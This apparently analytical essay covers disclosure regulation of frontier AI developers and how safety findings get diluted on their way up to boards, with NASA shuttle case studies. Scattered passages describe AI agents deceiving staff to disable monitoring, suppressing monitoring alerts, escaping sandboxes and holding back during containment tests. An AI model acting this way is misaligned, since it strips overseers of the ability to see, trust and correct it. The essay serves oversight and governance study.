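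New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. New York requires them to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, the state's AI office, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. They therefore can't wait for an investigation to end. If both reporting periods start at the same time, New York's deadline is 12 days earlier than California's. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for threats to life.

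DIGIT also has more say over the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Developers need its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas in California they only have to announce the change. National Law Review reports that current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. DIGIT may share these summaries with other government bodies. California's law allows the state to share incident reports but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

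A large developer must register before operating a frontier model in New York by filing a disclosure statement, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. It lets DIGIT know whom to call about a dangerous model in an emergency, but the company doesn't have to say in it whether any of its models are dangerous. A company that fails to file can be fined up to $1,000 a day. Registered companies also pay DIGIT's running costs, so the office depends less on the state budget.

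DIGIT can write further rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider new reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. This power could matter more than anything now in the text, because officials who find they are asking the wrong questions could change them without waiting for a new law. The state's Attorney General can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

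### The three regimes compared

The EU column includes documents and deadlines from the Code of Practice, which bind only as one way of complying with the Act.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models of systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
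| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Made public | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | As in California |
| Sent to the authority | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of risk from internal use every three months | The same summaries, within 30 days of the quarter's end; disclosure statement |
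| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Kept confidential | Full documents, trade secrets | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries |
| Who can check | AI Office, by demanding documents and testing the model | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | DIGIT, with help from a state research centre; Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
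| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety work.

China's rules come closer to a licence. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies must register a public generative AI service and pass a security assessment before release if the service could shape opinion or mobilize people. Officials mainly assess whether the service upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects users' rights. They don't currently use the assessment to look for the catastrophic risks that most concern overseers of frontier AI. Non-binding guidelines from September 2025 sort AI emergencies into four levels of severity and recommend how to respond. Zhang and colleagues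 want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and a safety framework like those in California and the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

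### What a share prospectus adds

Anthropic's share sale also created disclosure duties to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement. Directors are also liable unless they can show they investigated reasonably. This standard is tougher than Delaware's bad-faith test, and it gives Anthropic's directors a personal reason to check the prospectus's statements about safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus.

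As a listed company, Anthropic must also file quarterly and annual reports. It must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The rule covers breaches of a company's own systems, so it would not obviously apply if a company's model broke into someone else's.

Securities law is a poor substitute for safety law because it protects investors. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and kill ten million people. The expected death toll is 1,000 people a year, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value, which many of them would ignore.

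### A model used only inside the company

Suppose a large developer with staff in California and New York trains a model well above both compute thresholds. From 1 April to 30 June 2027, only the developer's staff use the model, mostly to write code for the company's next model, and nothing goes visibly wrong.

DIGIT would receive a summary of any risk assessment by 30 July, a month after staff stopped using the model. California's Office of Emergency Services might receive one around the end of June, if the developer files by calendar quarter. Neither law requires the summary to name the model, give the number of staff using it or state how long it works without supervision. The developer could cover all its internal models in a few paragraphs.

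The AI Office might receive nothing about the model's use. The AI Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that writes code for a commercial product is essential to that product, but nobody has tested the argument. If the developer released the model in Europe on 1 July, the AI Office would get a model report that day or within about three weeks, including an account of how the company had used the model to develop other models. The Office should already have received the notice that the model existed.

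British officials would learn only what the company chose to share. China's pre-release rules apply to services offered to the public, and South Korea's law probably doesn't cover a system that the company never offers to anyone.

Suppose that on 10 May a developer's staff discover that its model deceived them in order to switch off its monitoring, in a way that seriously raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer would have to notify New York by 13 May and California by 25 May. If the AI Act applied and the event amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would also have to notify the AI Office by 15 May. Incident reports reach regulators much sooner than the periodic summaries, but only if staff notice the deception.

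The company's directors could have known about the model on 1 April if a rule had required managers to tell them before staff started using a more capable model.

### Proposals for disclosing internal deployment

The laws do not specify what a summary should contain, which causes much of the difficulty in this example. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what to include. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. That scope seems sensible, because selling a model to the public does not make it safer to let it edit the company's training code.

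The proposed disclosure questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A developer would disclose how its internal models differ from those on sale and how they score on tests of AI research ability. It would say whether the models typically work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also say which uses it prohibits, roughly how many employees have access to the models, and whether anyone has deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors.

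The questions about usage look the most valuable. A regulator who learns that human review has fallen from 90% of changes to 20% in six months has reason to investigate, even without understanding the model. An auditor could also check the figure against the company's records. Test scores are less useful because the best models are approaching the maximum score on some tests.

Developers have reasons to object to disclosure. Competitors could learn about a new training run, and hackers, or a model that has read the disclosure, could learn how to avoid the safeguards. Companies might also shift computing power to internal research if they learned that a competitor was doing so. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They concede that this would not spare a company embarrassment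 if regulators disliked what they saw. Nor should it, since disclosure is meant to help regulators find practices they would object to.

They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. If this rule had covered everything on the list, officials would have learned about the model in the example around April instead of July. Charnock and colleagues cite a related proposal by Kwon and Casper (2026) for regular reports on internal models as well as incident reports. New York could probably go furthest without new legislation, because DIGIT can already add reporting requirements.

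### Self-description and enforceable promises

Critics of these laws complain that the disclosures are mostly developers' own accounts of themselves, an objection also made in the open letter to EU leaders. Supporters reply that developers are obliged to keep the promises they publish. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity, but now the Attorney General can also sue it.

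The California and New York laws are easiest to enforce when a company makes specific promises in its safety framework. If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, a prosecutor can establish whether they did, but a promise to take "appropriate" steps leaves little to enforce. The laws therefore give a cautious legal department a reason to make the next version of the framework vaguer. They also set no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

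In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The law let outsiders make a specific accusation, but OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous wording and gave the first interpretation of it.

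The EU's AI Act is stronger on this point because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks say, so the Commission can tell a company that its promises are inadequate. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. American penalties can add up over several violations, and a proven breach would also help shareholders suing the directors. Even so, a $1 million fine might not deter a developer in a hurry.

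Bengio and colleagues judged early in 2026 that it was too soon to know whether such rules work. The little evidence available now is mostly about paperwork. A year after the EU's duty to publish a summary of training data began, more than 30 companies had not published one. Some may have had only older models, which still have time to comply. But a missing public document is about the easiest violation to detect, and pursuing it still took a formal request. Compliance may well be worse for duties that outsiders can't observe.

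The evidence on incidents is more encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks before the public knew, and the Commission could then press for details. The companies might have done the same without a law, and the RubyGems case shows that formal reporting is still patchy. The Commission has not announced any violations or fines. California's first anonymized incident report is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws has made a frontier model less dangerous.

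## How reports change on the way up a large organisation

Board papers and summaries sent to regulators both start with an employee who ran a test and wrote down what happened. Several people then rewrite that account, and they can remove a serious doubt from it without lying, often without anyone noticing.

### From a doubt to a reassuring line

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 1,000 disguised requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the developer's filter blocks 970 of them. Only 8 of the 950 requests sent in a single message get through, but 22 of the 50 spread over several messages do.

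| Author | Text |
|---|---|
| Tester | The filter blocked 97% of requests, but 22 of the 50 that we split across several messages got through. We had two days and tried only English. |
| Team leader | The filter blocked 97% of requests. Split requests are a weakness and need more testing. |
| Head of safety | The filter blocks 97% of requests, and the team will keep testing. |
| Chief executive's staff | Chemical weapons: green. Hacking: green. Loss of control: green. |
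| Board paper | All safeguards meet the standard for release. |

The team leader has eight reports to fit on a page, so she keeps the average and leaves out the 44% failure rate. The head of safety then leaves out any mention of the weakness, partly because every team asks for more testing and partly because he is thinking about how the chief executive will react. The last time he raised a half-understood problem, it took up a week and came to nothing, so he would rather wait until the team knows more. That is reasonable, but by the time the team understands a problem fully, it may be too late to act on it.

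The chief executive's staff merge the findings of several teams. The chemical filter is rated green because it meets the 95% pass mark, and three green ratings make the overall rating green. The overall rating doesn't show how doubts add up. If five teams are each 95% sure that their own area is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 77%.

### Williamson's model of control loss

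The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that losses of this kind limit how large a firm can usefully grow. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

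*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out at length Williamson's argument that information loses quality on its way up and instructions on their way down, even if everyone has the same goals. Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out.

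If each hand-off from one layer to the next preserves the same fraction *a* of the important information in a report, the fraction left after *n* hand-offs is *a*ⁿ. When *a* is 0.9, 73% is left after three hand-offs and 59% after five.

Reports pass through more hand-offs as a company grows. If every manager has eight direct reports, a company with three layers below the chief executive has about 500 front-line staff (8³ = 512), and one with four layers has about 4,000 (8⁴ = 4,096). Reporting to the board adds one more hand-off. If each hand-off keeps 90% of what matters, directors would receive about 66% of it in the smaller company and 59% in the larger one.

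The larger company could remove a layer by giving each manager sixteen direct reports, but managers would have half as much time for each person. With these numbers, the change helps only if each hand-off still preserves at least 87% of the information.

The 0.9 is illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured the true figure at a frontier developer. The model also applies the same rate to all findings, but managers probably drop doubts more readily than reassuring findings. If each hand-off keeps 95% of the reassuring findings but only 80% of the doubts, five hand-offs keep 77% of the reassuring findings and 33% of the doubts. If doubts made up half of a tester's report, they would make up less than a third of what reached the board.

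Williamson also assumed that nothing systematically makes up for the losses. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller countered that effective monitoring could limit the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true, but a director who obtains the tester's own report can recover what the managers in between removed.

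### Why honest people shade their reports

Williamson's losses occur even when everyone wants the same thing. Managers and directors often want slightly different things, which causes a further loss. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a well-informed person reports to a decision-maker whose interests differ, the report in effect gives only a range in which the truth lies. As their interests diverge further, the ranges become fewer and wider, so the report becomes vaguer.

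An example using a formula from the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) shows why a manager might misreport a model's risk to the board. The manager knows the risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. He wants a level of precaution equal to the risk, while the board wants 10 points more. If the directors believed exact figures, a manager who saw a risk of 60 would report 50 to get precautions of 60. The directors would expect this and add something to every figure, which would give him a reason to understate the risk further.

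The manager can credibly give only two ratings, "low" for a risk below 70 and "high" for anything above it. The board sets precautions at the average risk in the rated range plus 10, which is 45 for "low" and 95 for "high". A manager who sees a risk of 80 won't call it low, because precautions of 45 would be too weak even for him. Both ratings are therefore honest, but "low" could mean a risk of 5 or 65.

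If the board wanted only 5 points more than the manager, he could credibly use three ratings, with boundaries at 53 and 87. If it wanted 25 points more, the directors would learn nothing from his ratings. In both cases where his ratings are useful, the most reassuring one covers the widest range, so directors should ask the most questions about the models that managers call safe.

The example assumes that the manager can say anything without penalty and that directors can't check it. A manager who expects directors to read the test results has a reason to be more precise. Directors can also bring the manager's interests closer to their own, for instance by ending a bonus that depends on the release date.

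### Challenger

Investigators documented both kinds of loss at NASA, the American space agency, after two space shuttle disasters. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could damage the rubber O-rings sealing the joints and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger launched at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

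*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

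Layers of management can't explain the whole spread, because the engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. A director who asked only a Rocketdyne engineer would have heard a figure about 33 times lower than Marshall's.

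Feynman thought NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they might have believed their own figure, which would mean that they and their engineers communicated incredibly badly. He did not decide between these explanations. Sobel and Crawford's model fits the funding motive, and Williamson's fits the bad communication.

Feynman also showed how officials had turned a warning into reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

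### Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers spent much of the flight trying to assess the damage, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced what happened to their doubts.

The engineers had estimated the damage with a model based on tests with much smaller debris. They titled one briefing slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". They mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. That made it 640 times larger, though later analysis put the figure at 400, and the test was therefore little help in predicting the damage. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested that the title should have called the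 models irrelevant. The investigators could see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, even after they had cut it to fit the schedule. The managers running the mission got a three-minute version. Engineers' emails about their worries never reached those managers. Shuttle managers had also refused a request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the evidence they needed.

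A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. Recordings show the leader of the managers' meetings hurrying to conclude that there was no safety issue. But rushing to that conclusion would have been harder if the managers had read in the slide's title that the tests did not apply.

The investigators also described an earlier warning that nobody discussed at the review for Columbia. Foam had damaged part of a booster on another shuttle flight in October 2002. At the review before the next launch, managers justified flying by repeating old assessments of foam loss, and that flight went well. After foam hit Columbia, the leader of the managers' meetings looked up the earlier justification and called it "lousy".

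### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its leaders' dependence on others for information, can keep the people overseeing a problem from seeing how serious it is.

NASA's review before each launch had four tiers, was open to everyone and encouraged challenge. But senior reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis. Once a team had judged a problem safe to fly with, reviewers at each tier built on that judgement. The internal safety staff could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally, and engineers did not bring it problems unless they had already classed them as serious.

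A board can know about every problem at a developer and still badly misjudge which ones matter. If directors ask whether managers are hiding anything, the managers may honestly say no. Directors would learn more by asking who, apart from the team responsible, has checked that a known problem is harmless.

### Remedies and their costs

If a director talks directly to the tester, information passes through one hand-off instead of five, which in Williamson's model raises the share that survives from 59% to 90%. After Challenger, NASA tried something similar by admitting engineers to every level of the launch review, instead of only the lower ones as before. Columbia's engineers still kept their concerns among colleagues, partly because of rank. Directors should therefore seek out engineers and question them, instead of waiting for them to speak up in a meeting that managers run.

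Directors also need to choose the right people to meet. If 5 employees out of 500 know about a problem, a director who meets 10 at random has only about a 10% chance of meeting someone who knows. Asking to meet whoever ran the test is better.

Managers can fairly object that directors undermine them by going straight to their staff. Staff who lose an argument may take it to the board, leaving managers responsible for decisions they can't enforce. Managers may then tell directors less, or discourage staff from recording early doubts. This objection is strong if directors give engineers instructions or settle their disputes, but much weaker if they only ask questions and discuss what they hear with managers before acting. Regular meetings with staff also help, because an employee who talks to a director then doesn't look like a troublemaker. Without such meetings, directors may depend on luck,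 as OpenAI's did when one happened to meet an employee who knew about the test in India.

Written dissent takes less of a director's time, but staff have to be willing to write it. Investigators found that people seldom used NASA's system for reporting hazards. Employees may fear reprisals, and company lawyers may worry that a shareholder will produce the warning in court. Requiring everyone to write an objection would probably fill the board's papers with mild ones that directors learn to skip. A better rule would let any tester attach an objection that managers may answer but not edit. The objection must also reach someone who can stop the release. Morton Thiokol's engineers did object, but the official inquiry found that managers tended to deal with problems themselves instead of passing them up.

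Directors can also ask for the raw results with every summary. Tufte notes that the Columbia investigators and a second review group in 2005 both judged technical reports better than slides. The drawback is the amount of material directors would have to read. NASA's list of critical items included 5,396 hazards, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 of those that could destroy a shuttle and its crew. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A board that receives everything may be no better informed, while its managers can say they disclosed everything.

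Directors can keep the work manageable by picking a few claims from the summary and having a technical adviser trace each one back to the original result. If one claim in five has lost an important caveat, checking three at random gives a 49% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten gives 89%. The adviser may have to read the most sensitive results in a secure room, since details of a successful attack would help an attacker. Testers who know that directors will see their work may also soften it before anyone else reads it, and comparing documents wouldn't reveal that. Still, most boards should probably start with this check, because it doesn't require an employee to take a risk and it leaves managers' authority intact.

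## Finding out who produced a safety result

An adviser who traces a claim back to the original test will often find only the company's name on it. Directors and regulators need to know who did the work, partly to check that nobody evaluated their own safeguard. A board that doesn't know which team's work kept a model safe may also cut that team's budget by mistake.

Who produced a result also affects how long it stays useful. Suppose a chemical weapons test depends on five specialists, each with a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If the test needs all five, the company has a 33% chance of being able to run it properly a year later. If any two could run it, the chance is over 99%. Directors should therefore ask how many people could repeat a test, as well as who ran it.

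### How size hides a team's contribution

Suppose an overseer sees a single figure for the whole company, such as the number of attacks its safeguards stopped this year. The figure is the sum of *n* teams' contributions, plus luck. Each team's contribution has variance *s* (a standard measure of how widely something varies), and luck has variance *t*. If all of these vary independently, the variance of the total is *ns* + *t*. When the total is better than expected, the best simple estimate of one team's part in the surprise is that team's share of the variance:

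credit for one team = *s* / (*ns* + *t*)

Suppose *s* and *t* are equal and the company stopped 20 more attacks than expected. If it has one team, the formula gives 1/2, so the overseer should credit the team with 10 of the extra attacks and attribute the other 10 to luck. If it has 99 teams, the formula gives 1/100, so each team gets credit for 0.2 attacks and all 99 together get credit for 19.8. The overseer of a large company can therefore be confident that its staff as a whole did well but have almost no idea which of them did.

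OpenAI is somewhere in between. Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee, listed at least six safety groups, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in The Verge's coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. If *s* equals *t*, each of six groups would get 1/7 of the credit.

An overseer who knows that one team's work matters most can give that team more of the credit. If one of the 99 teams has ten times the variance of each of the others, its share rises to about 9%. Measuring the team's own work separately helps much more, because the other 98 teams no longer obscure it.

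The formula also assumes that contributions add up, but those of safeguards often don't. Suppose an attacker has to get past a filter and then account monitoring, and each independently stops 90% of attacks. Together they stop 99%. Removing either one would lower that by 9 percentage points, yet each team can truthfully say that its safeguard stops 90% of attacks by itself. There is no single correct way to divide the credit. Switching off each safeguard in a controlled test would at least show what the company would lose without it, which is usually what a board needs to know when setting budgets.

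### Why shared credit weakens effort

Shared credit can also make the work worse. Suppose ten people split the value of what they produce equally. One of them could add $10,000 of value by working an extra week, which he would be willing to do for $3,000. He would receive only $1,000 of the added value, so he doesn't do the work, although the group would have gained a net $7,000.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), the economist Bengt Holmstrom showed that a cleverer split would not solve this. He studied teams in which nobody can observe individual effort, only the total output. If the members share everything they produce, no rule for dividing it will lead all of them to choose the level of effort that is best for the team.

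Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) explain why. To deter someone from slacking, the team must cut his pay by more than the slacking is worth to him. Nobody knows who slacked, so the team must cut everyone's pay by that much. When effort is at its best level, a small amount of slacking is worth about as much to the slacker as the lost output is to the team. In a team of ten, total pay would therefore have to fall by about ten times the lost output. But if the members always share out exactly what they produce, total pay falls only by the lost output.

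The solution is to let some of the money go to someone outside the team. For example, an owner could pay each member a fixed bonus if the team reaches its target, and keep the money if it doesn't. This is risky for safety work because the people who would lose the bonus often control the evidence, and if one serious incident means they all lose it, they all have a reason to call the incident minor.

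Smaller teams are a safer remedy. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. Comparing teams can also help, although Holmstrom found that competition is useful only for the information it reveals. For example, if two teams' filters face the same attackers in the same week, comparing their results removes some of the effect of luck.

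These models assume that people care only about their pay and how hard they work. Many safety researchers chose the job because the risks worry them, so the effect on their effort is probably weaker. The effect on budgets may be larger, because safety teams compete for computing power with teams whose products bring in revenue. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, never received the computing power the company had promised, according to a Fortune report cited by the newsletter Obsolete.

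### Credit for prevention

A team that prevents an accident has less to show for its work than one that responds to an accident. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why most organizations gain so little from well-known methods of improving their operations. They found that the trouble came from how a new effort interacted with the organization's existing structures, including economic and social ones, and had little to do with the choice of method. One such difficulty is the lack of credit for prevention described in the title.

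Suppose a flaw in a developer's sandbox, the isolated environment where it tests models, gives AI agents a 10% chance of escaping each year. An engineer spends the spring trying to fix it. Later that year, a colleague works all weekend to shut down agents that escaped through a different flaw. Managers will remember the colleague's work, but the engineer can only point out that no agents escaped through the flaw she worked on. That was 90% likely even if her repair failed. A director who was initially 50% sure that the repair worked should be only 53% sure after one year without such an escape, and 74% sure after ten.

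The Hugging Face attack made some preventive measures easier to justify. Since July, OpenAI has cut off internet access for the computers it uses for frontier training. An employee who proposed this in June would have been asking researchers to accept a serious inconvenience to prevent something that had not happened.

Overseers can credit prevention more fairly by asking for a comparison. The developer could keep a copy of the old sandbox and have the same models attack both versions. If they escape from the old one in 12 of 100 attempts and from the new one in none, the engineer who built the new one has her evidence without waiting ten years. Directors should also ask who introduced the flaw behind a successful rescue, since it may have been the rescuers themselves.

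### Blame and the problem of many hands

Blame is as hard to assign as credit. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defines "the problem of many hands" as the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many individuals contribute to an organization's decisions. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or by blaming everyone. In *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted willingly, and then to examine their excuses.

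California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is for an outsider to ask those questions. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an "internal culture" at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. The defendants are two OpenAI organizations and up to 100 unnamed "Does", California's usual placeholder for people a plaintiff may identify later. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them matters for Thompson's purposes, because only someone who missed the signs can plead ignorance.

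Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to describe all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whichever account is fairer, an investigator can do little more than blame the company's culture without the incident records.

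Overseers also need to know who could overrule the staff. Survivors of a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 are suing OpenAI, whose chatbot the alleged shooter had used for violent conversations. They allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The claim is unproven, but if it is true, anyone who judged the safety team by the outcome would be blaming it despite its having given the right advice.

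### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for hacking, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

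OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

News outlets responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget apologized in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for the earlier version of the story, and said it understood that only the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had changed. TNW left its article up, added a note that included the denial, and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed how OpenAI had divided the work. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presented the break-up as fact. A regulator who searched for confirmation would have found plenty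 of articles, but many relied on the same newspaper report.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI could reasonably say that a team still exists if the same people are doing the same work, and the newspaper could reasonably say it is gone if nobody leads it as a unit. Some of the change was also old, since an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams.

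The Preparedness team's leadership had also changed often. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the top job in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left it by April 2025. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and moved after about five months to work on the implications of self-improving AI. A good result from the team in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI does the same work now.

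The team's senior management also changed. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Jain became his interim replacement. The safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, who would be in charge of both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety staff needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Earlier involvement is an advantage, since advice that arrives the week before a launch is easy to ignore. But the new structure also makes one executive responsible both for building models and for finding reasons to hold them back.

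An outsider could learn from public statements who held the most senior jobs and that three research leaders reported to Jain, but not those leaders' names, how many people worked for them, or whether anyone was still comparing risks across the three areas.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability might have reached the level the company calls critical. This was OpenAI's most reassuring decision that summer, but TNW noted that the company had not said who made it. If the decision rested on an assessment the Preparedness team finished in July, the reorganization may have weakened the process that worked. If the new research leaders made the decision, the new arrangement passed its first test. OpenAI's directors could find out by asking for its June and August staff lists and the assessment behind the decision, with its authors' names.

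### Results that AI systems produce

AI systems now do some of the research that overseers have to judge. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In August, it also reported on AI systems that work as automated alignment researchers.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, which is a weakness. But the models put Claude's share at only 1% in February, so if the same raters applied the same standard in both months, they can't have been mistaking much human work for Claude's. Researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the work themselves without seeing the models' answers. Even an accurate percentage would not measure the quality of the work.

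Anthropic described its human check as supervision of the work Claude leads. Supervision could mean that a researcher repeated the experiment, or that a manager read a summary and approved it. An overseer should ask what share of the results a person reproduced, and how that person chose which ones to reproduce.

Random checks catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 findings and a researcher repeats 50 at random. If 5% of the findings are wrong, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling would therefore reveal general carelessness but would probably miss a model that misreported one crucial test. Researchers should always repeat the findings that a release depends on.

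Asking more agents for their opinion helps less than it seems to. A hundred copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred separate experts.

OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are not supposed to talk to. The models may well find weaknesses that people would miss. But a model that held back, as some have in experiments, would make the containment look stronger than it is. The logs may not show whether a model held back, either. The Associated Press reported that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Staff should keep records of an agent's actions where the agent can't change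 them.

### A provenance record

An overseer can track all this with a one-page provenance record for each important result. The example below covers OpenAI's November 2026 claim that it continuously tests its containment in this way. Developers make similar claims in system cards.

| Question | Public answer | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the test? | OpenAI | The team and the people |
| Who ran it? | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models | Which models, and who set their task and scored their attempts |
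| Who chose what to report? | OpenAI | Who wrote the claim, and who approved or cut it |
| Who could block the model after a bad result? | OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. | Who carries out the first review, and who can overrule them |
| To whom do the testers report? | Research leaders for three risk areas, including cybersecurity, report to Jain. | Whether the people who run this test work for any of them |
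| Are they still employed there? | None | The whole answer, since nobody has named them |

Every row in the table has a blank, and the most complete answer describes committees rather than individuals. The membership of those committees is only partly public. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and that the company's safety framework did not name the group's members.

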